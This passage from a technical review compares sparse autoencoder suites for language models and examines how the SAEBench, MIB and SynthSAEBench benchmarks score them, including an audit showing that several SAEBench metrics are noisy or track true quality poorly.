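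McDougall and colleagues announced that the release involved about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as in 2024, and over one trillion trained parameters. They also said Matryoshka training resolves "certain flaws" in the first suite. In their technical report, they are more cautious and list whether Matryoshka autoencoders help with feature splitting as an open problem.

### A penalty with a target

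Under the 2024 penalty, Google had to try different values of λ and see what L0 resulted. Gemma Scope 2 builds the desired L0, written L* here, into the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2/L*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

The penalty is zero when exactly L* latents are active, and it grows with the square of the distance from L*. Its slope with respect to the number of active latents is 4λ(‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)/L*. With a target of 50, the slope is 4λ at 100 active latents, 0.8λ at 60 and −0.8λ at 40. The penalty therefore raises the thresholds when too many latents are active and lowers them when too few are. Extra latents generally improve the reconstruction, so training should settle slightly above the target, where the gain from one more latent equals the slope of the penalty.

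McDougall and colleagues say the factor 2/L* makes the pressure at twice the target roughly equal to that of the old penalty. But the old penalty has a slope of λ everywhere, while the printed formula has a slope of 4λ at twice the target. A factor of 1/(2L*) would give the equality they describe. The difference matters little in practice, since lowering λ has the same effect as correcting the factor, but it is relevant to anyone who reimplements the formula.

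The formula also has a side effect if the training code applies it to each token separately, as printed. Suppose the target is 50 and two tokens have 20 and 80 active latents. Their average equals the target, but each adds 36λ to the loss, whereas two tokens with 50 active latents each would add nothing. The old penalty is the same for both pairs. The new one therefore pushes every token towards the same number of active latents, although Google preferred JumpReLU to TopK partly because it lets that number vary between tokens. Averaging the number over a batch before squaring would avoid this.

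The other new term penalises latents that fire too often. Lieberum and colleagues still saw a cluster of these in the first suite. A latent's firing frequency is the fraction of a batch on which it fires, so the gradient estimate that trains the thresholds also works for this penalty. The original JumpReLU paper replaced the ordinary sparsity penalty with a frequency penalty. Gemma Scope 2 uses both, and an aggressive version of the frequency penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

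### What Google now regards as open

McDougall and colleagues repeat word for word the 2024 report's statement that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of quality, with the same three citations from 2024. The intervening work, including SAEBench, may not have changed Google's view, or nobody may have revised the sentence.

The two reports list different open problems. The 2024 list had a heading for improvements to SAEs, with questions such as how to capture circular features and how far the weights can be compressed. It also included the question of whether SAEs "really find the 'true' concepts in a model". The 2025 list drops both the heading and that question. It adds auditing games, in which researchers try to find out whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal, and the question of how SAEs perform against simple baselines on practical tasks. Together with these changes, McDougall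 and colleagues' remark that they are less excited about new architectures suggests that the team has stopped looking for a better design because it cares more about whether the existing one is useful, not because it considers the design proven.

### What other suites copied

In October 2024, a team at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutions released *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, explicitly to spare others from redundant training. For each of the model's 32 layers, it has four kinds of dictionary in two widths. It covers the same three sites as Google and adds transcoders, but the team trained the dictionaries with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU with a single threshold.

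The Qwen Team (2026) released *Qwen-Scope*, a suite of autoencoders for seven of its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The suite covers every layer but only the residual stream. The paper is mainly about using the latents, which the team tried on tasks such as classifying toxic text and stopping a model from switching languages mid-answer.

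*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a much smaller project. Its autoencoders are used to select features for a draft model, and each was trained on 110 million tokens of code, compared with 4 to 16 billion tokens for the dictionaries in Gemma Scope.

| | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.8-27B-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | TopK | TopK | TopK |
| Active latents per token | 50 | 50 or 100 | 50 |
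| Latents per entry of the activation | 8 or 32 | 16, and also 64 for mixture-of-experts models | 8 |
| Remedy for dead latents | Start with a large k and lower it over the first 10% of training | Auxiliary loss, weight 1/32 | Auxiliary loss on 512 latents, weight 1/32 |
| Training text | SlimPajama, a public dataset | In-house pretraining data | Code |

The two Qwen suites took the auxiliary loss and its weight from OpenAI. *Llama Scope* needed no auxiliary loss because dead latents were rarely a problem. It adapted an idea from Anthropic by taking the length of each latent's decoder column into account when ranking latents for TopK. Its learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴ is more than ten times Google's.

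*Llama Scope* also tested its choice of TopK against the older ReLU design. At three layers, TopK cut L0 from about 150 to 50 with equal or better fidelity. GPT-4o's clarity ratings for 768 latents did not differ significantly between the two designs. The team's reading of a subset suggested that about 10% were not interpretable at all.

Suites for Gemma 4 came from outside Google. In June 2026, David Chanin, first author on *A is for Absorption*, published Matryoshka autoencoders with about 65,000 latents for the E2B model. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing latents, hosts them along with a Matryoshka dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the 31B model. All of these were trained on the residual stream. *gemma-loupe* (shaw, 2026) covers all 35 text layers of the E2B model using English web text, and shaw warns that the latents may be worse for other languages. Similarly, Google's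 2024 autoencoders did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, and Lieberum and colleagues blamed the mostly English training data.

### Agreement, or the price of training afresh?

Downloading a suite is weak evidence that a researcher agrees with its design. A researcher studying every layer of a 9-billion-parameter model can use Gemma Scope for free or train an alternative at a cost equal to a sizeable share of the model's own training budget. Even one with strong objections to JumpReLU might reasonably choose Gemma Scope.

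Teams that trained their own suites tell us more, because they had to make these choices themselves. They agree on reconstructing the residual stream with a thresholded or top-k encoder, covering every layer, and using an L0 of roughly 50 to 100. They do not agree on Google's training method. All three suites in the table above used TopK, as did several others that Neuronpedia lists, including Andy Arditi's BatchTopK autoencoders for gpt-oss and EleutherAI's for Llama-3.1-8B. Google seems to have moved towards them, since its quadratic penalty gives JumpReLU the direct control over L0 that made TopK attractive. McDougall and colleagues say they typically train Google's multi-layer models with BatchTopK and convert them to JumpReLU afterwards, much as *Llama Scope* does with TopK.

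The open releases may agree on an L0 that is too low. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents for most uses and an L0 of 30 to 60, far below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tentative estimate of 200. These suites don't settle the question, because their makers judge L0 mainly by reconstruction and by how readable the latents are. Gemma Scope 2 does include dictionaries with an L0 of 150, so users can check whether a higher L0 works better.

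It is hard to say how many studies rely on these releases, because the landing page that McDougall and colleagues set up on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has no download count, and citation counts would include papers that only mention the suites. But much of the research on the faults of autoencoders does depend on them. The absorption results for "short" come from a Gemma Scope dictionary, and Leask and colleagues used the same suite in their work on canonical units. Findings about "sparse autoencoders" in general are therefore often based on one team's recipe and one family of models.

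*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that a low overall FVU can hide reconstruction error in the newer suite, Gemma Scope 2, a problem its users would otherwise inherit without noticing. In many language models, a few extremely large entries put most of the variance in activations along a single direction. Autoencoders reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, which lowers the overall FVU. In Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside that direction is about 2.1 times the overall figure.

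The effect is much smaller in some other released dictionaries because of how their makers normalised the activations. The choice of training tokens can matter as much. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text lowers that direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, and *Llama Scope* leaves out the marker that opens each text. The Qwen Team discards activations of extreme length, which mostly occur at the first token. These steps are described in only a sentence or two of the training details, but they can affect a comparison of FVU between suites as much as the choice between TopK and JumpReLU.

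## How does SAEBench score an autoencoder, and what did it find?

Until 2025, researchers usually judged a new autoencoder design by plotting its fidelity against L0 and checking whether its curve lay above those of other designs. This plot doesn't measure most of what people want from an autoencoder, so many teams also rated how easily someone could describe its latents.

People rated some latents by hand, but could only get through a few hundred. For larger samples, researchers borrowed a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had devised for neurons. One language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of it. Another uses the description to predict the latent's activations on new passages, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that laboratories then took different approaches.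 Bricken and colleagues applied the method directly, while Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 grade descriptions against a rubric. Gao and colleagues objected that the method favours recall, so a description can score well by covering a latent's activations even if it also fits passages where the latent doesn't fire.

Automated ratings did not reliably distinguish one design from another. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that no single measure was enough, and built SAEBench, a suite of eight evaluations.

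### Seven designs under the same conditions

Karvonen and colleagues released a beta version of SAEBench in December 2024 and presented the full benchmark at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They trained their own autoencoders in seven designs: ReLU with Anthropic's April 2024 penalty, gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka (with BatchTopK), and p-annealing, a ReLU variant whose penalty moves closer to a count of active latents during training. They used three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and aimed for six values of L0 from 20 to 640. Each autoencoder reads the residual stream, either at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. These designs, widths, L0 targets and models give 252 combinations, and the paper reports results for over 200 autoencoders.

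Every autoencoder was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, which removes many of the differences that made the 2024 comparisons hard to trust. Google used far more data for Gemma Scope, but when Karvonen and colleagues scored some autoencoders at several points in training, most scores were close to their final values by 50 million tokens. They warn that small numerical gains after that may still come with large improvements in quality.

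Running all eight evaluations takes about 110 minutes per autoencoder on one consumer graphics card, after some one-off preparation.

### Reconstruction and automated interpretability

The core evaluation measures L0, the share of loss recovered, and extras such as the number of latents that fire very often. Good scores mean that the language model still works on the reconstructions, but they don't show that anyone can understand the latents. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call the curve of fidelity against L0 necessary but not sufficient.

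For automated interpretability, SAEBench samples 1,000 latents that are not dead and uses the language model GPT-4o mini as the judge. For each latent, the judge first gets passages on which the latent fires, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description. It then gets 14 unmarked passages in random order: the two with the strongest activations, two sampled with probability proportional to activation, and ten chosen at random. It has to pick out the passages on which the latent fires using only the description, and its accuracy is the score.

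For example, a latent might fire on names of rivers and lakes. If the judge is shown mostly rivers, it might describe the latent as "names of rivers". In the test, it could then miss a passage about Lake Geneva and wrongly pick a random passage about a late parcel from Amazon.

| Passages | Number | Latent fires | Judge expects it to fire | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
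| Sampled by activation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| All | 14 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The latent scores 12 out of 14, or 86%. This is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always answered "no" would score 10 out of 14, or 71%, if the latent fires on none of the random passages.

A high score means that a short description is enough to recognise most passages on which the latent fires, but not that the model uses the latent. The score also reveals little about absorption, because ten random passages will seldom include the rare words on which a latent should fire but doesn't. On Pythia-1B, autoencoders trained on the real model scored only slightly higher than autoencoders trained on a copy with random weights. Even so, the latents in Gemma Scope scored far higher than MLP neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or single entries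 of the residual stream.

### Sparse probing and absorption

Sparse probing checks whether a few latents are enough to recognise a human-labelled concept. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions in biographies, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, it averages each latent's value over each text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a simple classifier on those k latents, using 4,000 texts, and tests it on 1,000 others.

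If the classifier is accurate with k = 1, the dictionary has a latent that tracks the concept closely. But the test uses only the best latents for 35 concepts, so a dictionary could score well even if most of its other latents meant nothing. The scores also fell within a narrow range, which made it hard to rank designs, widths or values of L0.

The absorption evaluation uses the first-letter task from *A is for Absorption*, but with a different calculation. The original measured how much a latent affected the model's answer, which works only in the earlier layers. SAEBench measures how much each latent contributes along the direction of a probe for the letter, so it works at any layer. It also catches partial absorption, where the main latent still fires but too weakly. If the main latents for S fall short on a token that the probe classifies correctly, its score is

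(contribution of other latents) / (contribution of main latents + contribution of other latents)

If the main S latents contribute 2 units along the probe's direction on "short" and other latents contribute 6, the score for that token is 6/8 = 0.75. Tokens without absorption score 0, and the final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The paper's charts plot 1 minus this average, so higher is better.

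A good score means that the latents for a letter account for most of its representation. But under the settings used, every other latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, so small accidental overlaps may raise the measured absorption. Like the original test, this one covers only spelling.

### Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates SHIFT, a method in which a person removes a bias from a classifier by switching off latents. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier therefore learns gender as well as profession. They then set to zero the latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on a balanced set of men and women in both professions.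 The score is

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, A_abl is its accuracy after the latents are switched off, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If these are 60%, 72% and 90%, SCR is 0.12/0.30 = 0.4, so switching off the latents recovers 40% of the accuracy lost to the bias. The benchmark repeats this for four pairs of professions, and for four pairs of product categories with the reviewer's sentiment in place of gender.

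Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the latents for one class affects only that class's probe, so it does not need a bias to remove. It uses one probe for each of five professions and one for each of five product categories. If switching off the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 on average, that class contributes 0.18 to the score. The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order and would give −0.18, although the text treats a high score as good.

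High scores on SCR and TPP indicate that a small group of latents holds most of one concept and little of the others. Karvonen and colleagues set latents to zero as a strict test, because a concept disappears completely only if all of its latents are switched off. But both evaluations work on stored activations and never run the language model, so they can't show that the model relies on those latents. Each also uses only two datasets. TPP was higher for the Pythia-1B copy with random weights than for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the random model's weaker probes and advise against comparing TPP scores across models.

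### RAVEL and unlearning

RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes what the language model writes. For example, it tries to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. Karvonen and colleagues run the autoencoder on "Paris" and "Tokyo" and copy some of Tokyo's latent values into Paris. A mask trained on 7,000 labelled examples selects which latents to copy. The final score averages how often the intended attribute changes (cause) and how often the others stay the same (isolation). The tests cover cities and Nobel laureates.

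A high RAVEL score means the dictionary can separate related facts well enough to edit one of them. The chosen latents may still miss part of the concept, because changing a few important ones can be enough to alter the answer.

The unlearning evaluation tests whether an autoencoder can be used to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while keeping everything else. SAEBench finds latents that fire often on biology text and rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to large negative values whenever they fire. It tries 16 combinations of settings, discards any that reduce accuracy on unrelated questions to below 99%, and reports the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among the rest. Both question sets contain only questions that the unedited model reliably answers correctly.

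Of SAEBench's eight evaluations, unlearning is the closest to a practical task. However, Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge for only one of the existing unlearning tests, and multiple-choice accuracy may not detect knowledge that remains in the model.

### Scores for one autoencoder

Karvonen and colleagues mostly published curves, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives numerical results for a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The comparison values for sparse probing and RAVEL come from the SAEBench paper.

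| Evaluation | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.84 | 0.71 for always answering "no" |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.72 | 0.65 for plain entries of the activation |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.85 | – |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.17 | 1 if the bias disappears |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.35 | 1 if the bias disappears |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.09 | 0 if there is no targeted effect |
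| RAVEL | 0.71 | 0.87 for a method trained with labels |

The interpretability score is less than halfway from the floor to a perfect 1. Switching off ten latents removes only about a sixth of the bias, so the dictionary represents gender or sentiment across many latents.

### Reconstruction did not predict the other scores

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappeared, though p-annealing and ReLU still recovered less.

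The other evaluations gave different rankings. Matryoshka, only fifth on reconstruction, was best or close to best on five of the eight evaluations at an L0 of about 40 to 200: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. It beat the other designs by 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than p-annealing but consistently had more absorption. ReLU did worst on reconstruction, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but it was the best at sparse probing with a single latent when the SAEs had about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. The newer designs other than Matryoshka were hard to distinguish.

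Wider dictionaries recovered more loss and had higher interpretability scores, but most designs got worse on absorption and SCR as they grew. Matryoshka, which uses nested dictionaries, generally held steady or improved. The other designs still generally did worse on SCR as they grew when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents switched off from 5 to 500. This suggests that the decline didn't happen only because switching off 20 latents changes a smaller share of a wide dictionary.

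No single L0 was best on every metric. Low values helped interpretability, while TPP and RAVEL scores were unexpectedly better at values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tentative estimate of about 200 for Gemma 2 2B is right, that range is too low for this model, and latents trained within it will mix features.

SAEBench concludes that gains on proxy metrics "do not reliably translate to better practical performance". Its rankings support a narrower claim, that reconstruction is a poor guide to the other seven scores. Most of those scores are proxies too. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic, and SCR and TPP test classifiers that the benchmark builds. They also acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the tasks.

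There are two further reasons for caution about Matryoshka's lead. First, its advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this smaller model may represent professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work, but that leaves one language model as the main evidence. Second, Neel Nanda worked on both the Matryoshka design and the benchmark, though all seven designs went through the same code.

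SAEBench results can depend heavily on how the autoencoders are trained. In the beta version, ReLU autoencoders had less absorption than newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues switched to Anthropic's improved ReLU training recipe, ReLU autoencoders had the most absorption. The researchers believe the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents.

### How later papers use the suite

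Chanin calls SAEBench the de facto standard, although his audit finds several of its scores unreliable. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses SAEBench for all of its autoencoder metrics. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) applies it to Gemma 2 2B and 9B and to a model from another family, Qwen-2.5-3B, where absorption again rose with dictionary size. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites SAEBench results as a reason to build on the Matryoshka design.

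These papers are more alike in the software they use than in how they judge results. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that SCR could range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many latents it switched off, so it gave more weight to RAVEL. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* switches off between 2 and 100 latents, while the original paper switched off between 5 and 500.

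The suite has also become a target for automated research. When the beta came out, Karvonen commented that improving autoencoders might suit AI agents, since training six small ones on Gemma 2 2B cost about a dollar. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) gives coding agents a task of this kind, but leaves out the automated interpretability, absorption, RAVEL and unlearning tests. An improvement counts only if it holds at several sparsity levels, on two model families and across random seeds. Agents may not cite better probing or TPP scores as evidence that their latents are interpretable.

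### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

SAEBench mainly ranks autoencoders against one another. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares autoencoders with other ways of finding a concept inside a model. It also tests methods for finding circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task.

Researchers test whether a method has found a concept by swapping that concept between two inputs. For example, the sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, while 30 + 47 does not. They run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the method has found the right features, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that have the predicted effect.

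The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope and *Llama Scope*, and a mask trained on labelled examples chose the relevant latents. Masks were trained in the same way to choose individual entries of the activation and principal components. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses the labels to learn new directions for each concept. The table gives averages over layers, in per cent.

| Method | Multiple-choice answer, Gemma 2 2B | Multiple-choice answer, Llama-3.1-8B | City's continent, Gemma 2 2B | Carried one, Llama-3.1-8B |
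|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 | 94 | 75 | 54 |
| Plain entries | 84 | 86 | 66 | 47 |
| SAE latents | 73 | 80 | 64 | 38 |
| Principal components | 57 | 65 | 63 | 37 |
| Whole activation | 61 | 77 | 48 | 35 |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the labels. Comparing latents with plain entries is fairer because both methods use the same kind of mask. Plain entries scored higher in all 16 averages that Mueller and colleagues report for both. The gap was often small, and at the best layer it sometimes reversed. For example, on continents in Gemma 2 2B, latents scored 72% and plain entries 71%. The benchmark covers only concepts that researchers have already defined, so it does not test whether autoencoders can reveal unexpected ones.

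Few researchers have entered the benchmark's competition so far. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered the circuit track and only one entered the track on concepts. That team submitted two extensions of DAS, and nobody submitted a new autoencoder. On continents in Llama-3.1-8B, the better extension scored 84%, against 75% for DAS and 64% for the original SAE entry.

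## Can the SAEBench scores tell a better autoencoder from a worse one?

SAEBench's scores are hard to check because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial activations from a known list of features. They trained autoencoders on these activations and measured how much of the list the autoencoders recovered. In May 2026, Chanin used the same data in an audit of SAEBench, which he had helped to write.

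### Artificial activations with known features

The artificial activations have 768 entries and contain 16,384 features, each with its own direction. A generator makes each activation in four steps:

1. It draws one random number per feature and activates the feature if the number exceeds a threshold. The numbers are correlated, so some features tend to be active together. The most common features are active on up to 40% of activations and the rarest on about 0.05%.
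2. It gives each active feature a strength, which averages about 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature below the top of a tree can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's four children can be active at once. Children are stronger when their parent is.
4. It multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds up the results and adds a constant bias.

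About 34 features are active on average. The directions are random and overlap slightly, so the data also contain superposition. A feature's closest neighbour has an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15. For N random directions in D dimensions, this figure is roughly √(2 ln N / D), which gives 0.16 here and 0.13 for a billion features in Gemma 2 2B. It grows so slowly with N that 16,384 features can stand in for a far larger number. (The paper prints the formula without the 2, which would give 0.11.)

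Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They use two main scores to compare an autoencoder with the ground truth.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the directions of the latents match those of the true features. The Hungarian algorithm pairs latents with true features, and MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs.

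F1 measures how accurately latents fire when their features are present. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matches best. Suppose that feature is present in 100 activations, and the latent fires on 120, including 90 of those 100. Its precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.9, so F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.82. A perfect dictionary scores 1 on both MCC and F1.

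### How the designs scored

The *SynthSAEBench* documentation from Decode Research gives the following averages. Most are for an L0 of 25, about the true number of active features among the 4,096 most common.

| Design | F1 | MCC | Variance explained | F1 at an L0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 78% | 0.86 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 79% | 0.82 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 80% | 0.82 |
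| ReLU with L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 77% | 0.58 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 84% | 0.44 |

Matching pursuit autoencoders have no separate encoder. They pick the latent that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what remains.

Several of these results match findings from real language models. Matryoshka autoencoders have the best latents but reconstruct worse than most, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally well. Raising L0 improves recall and lowers precision. Classifiers trained with labels on the same activations reach an F1 of 0.97, well above any of the autoencoders.

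Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take these matches as evidence that the benchmark carries over to real models. The evidence is weaker for Matryoshka's lead, because two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, which Matryoshka training was designed to handle. The lead also depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, Matryoshka's F1 is only 0.04 higher than BatchTopK's, and its MCC is slightly lower.

They also found a fault in matching pursuit that earlier work had not identified. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, most designs explained less of the variance, but matching pursuit explained more while its F1 and MCC fell. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to lower its error. Nobody could have seen this in a language model, because its true features are unknown.

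Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the autoencoders themselves are at fault, since the artificial features are linear directions, as the method assumes. But the recommended width also limits the scores. The benchmark's author says in a comment under his follow-up post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, that a decoder with 4,096 latents reached an MCC of only about 0.87 even when he trained it on the true feature strengths. The results also depend on the data. In a separate synthetic test with more crowded directions, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none of the true features.

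The follow-up post also describes running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, in a loop to look for improvements. With a few hints from the post's author, the model raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was to start training with a high k and lower it gradually. Another was to pass the reconstruction error back through the encoder once, add 0.3 times the result to the first outputs, and choose the active latents again.

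He suspects that some of the gain is specific to this artificial model. The extra encoder step seemed to break on language models at the same setting, and he could not show decisively on SAEBench that the changes help. The scores were noisy and often conflicted, and he estimated that testing a single change properly could easily cost more than $1,000.

### The same autoencoder, scored five times

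Chanin's audit covers SAEBench's scores for sparse probing, automated interpretability, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, as well as sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It leaves out the absorption score, which tests for a single fault, and the unlearning score, which needs a chat model.

For the first test, he ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any variation comes from the evaluation itself. The number of latents in the table is the number the probe uses or the test switches off.

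| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
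| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

SCR and TPP look worse in percentage terms partly because their scores are close to zero. In absolute terms, SCR with 10 latents varies about as much as sparse probing with one. RAVEL's figure is low because the errors in its two halves, cause and isolation, mostly cancelled out in the average. Each half varied by almost 3% on its own.

The last column says how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be before the gap is unlikely to be noise, if each was scored once. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two has a standard deviation of s√2. The usual multiplier for 95% confidence is 1.96, but s comes from only five runs, so Chanin uses the larger value for a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, 2.78:

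minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

He also tested a 16,000-latent autoencoder from the same layer as the 65,000-latent one. Its average TPP score with 50 latents is 0.138, compared with 0.094 for the larger one. The gap of 0.044 is below the threshold of 3.93 × 0.021 ≈ 0.083, so someone who ran TPP once on each and got these scores could not tell which was better.

Averaging five runs for each autoencoder lowers the threshold to 2.31 × √(2/5) × 0.021 ≈ 0.031, and the gap then counts as reliable. (The audit puts the multiplier for five runs at about 1.0 s, but its own formula gives 1.5 s.)

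Other scores separate the same two autoencoders after a single run, but which one is better depends on the score. The narrower one scores 0.113 higher on SCR with 10 latents, far above the threshold of 0.031. The wider one scores 0.019 higher on automated interpretability, just above that score's threshold of 0.016.

The threshold accounts only for noise in the evaluation. It can show that two particular autoencoders differ, but a second training run of either design might score differently.

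### Scores that fall during training

Chanin's second test assumes that a good score should rise as an autoencoder trains. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with k at 50 or 100, and scored each one repeatedly over 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score improved. SCR and TPP with 500 latents fell for all four autoencoders, TPP by about 0.03 to 0.06 per billion tokens. With 10 latents, TPP rose, but SCR still fell for the two BatchTopK autoencoders.

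A good metric's score can fall during training. Training minimises reconstruction error, which can reward absorption and hedging, so some latents could get worse as the error falls. But it would be surprising if this made a barely trained autoencoder better than a finished one, and whether TPP rises or falls during training should not depend on how many latents the test switches off.

He also tested whether the scores could separate autoencoders that differ only slightly, the comparison researchers usually need. He trained four Matryoshka variants, each with three random seeds, that differed in how many nested sizes each training step included. For each of 34 scores, he measured how much of the variation came from the variant, the training seed and changes between checkpoints. In simulations of pure noise, the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than one in a thousand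 trials.

Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark. Three measure reconstruction, and one is the share of latents that are alive. The other three are the sae-probes scores with one latent and with five, and RAVEL's combined score. Twelve more showed weaker signs of a difference.

Even seven may be too many, because the simulation treated every checkpoint as independent. A training seed can shift all the checkpoints in its run together, so chance can produce larger differences between variants than the simulation allowed for. For RAVEL, the seed accounted for as much of the variation as the variant did, and the ranking of the variants changed considerably from seed to seed. The two sae-probes results are safer, because the seed accounted for less than 10% of their variation.

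The scores also ranked the autoencoders differently. Chanin compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The average correlation was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, which differ a lot, and 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka variants. For those variants, the rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents had a correlation of −0.4.

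### Scores against known quality

The third test uses the artificial activations. Chanin trained the five designs in the SynthSAEBench table at seven values of L0, giving 35 autoencoders, and wrote synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to predict whether a certain feature is active. He then compared how the autoencoders ranked on each score with how they ranked on MCC. The number of latents is in brackets.

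| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature | +0.70 (1) | +0.76 (4) | +0.49 (16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10) | +0.46 (100) | +0.60 (500) |
| SCR | +0.65 (10) | −0.15 (100) | −0.64 (500) |

Sparse probing ranks autoencoders fairly well but hardly separates the good ones. With 16 latents, almost all of them scored over 99% accuracy, though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

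Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features, and SCR with 10 latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even though SCR at that setting looks as good as some of the probing results. With 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to get worse SCR scores. TPP's correlation with F1 was negative at every setting in the table. With 10 latents, TPP tracked MCC better on features that the dictionary had no room for than on those it should have learned.

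He also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC fell from +0.90 to −0.10 when he changed the artificial data. This is fairly weak evidence because each correlation is based on a ranking of only five autoencoders. Sparse probing's correlation dropped to zero on one version of the data. He attributes this to the shape of the MCC curve, not to a fault in the metric.

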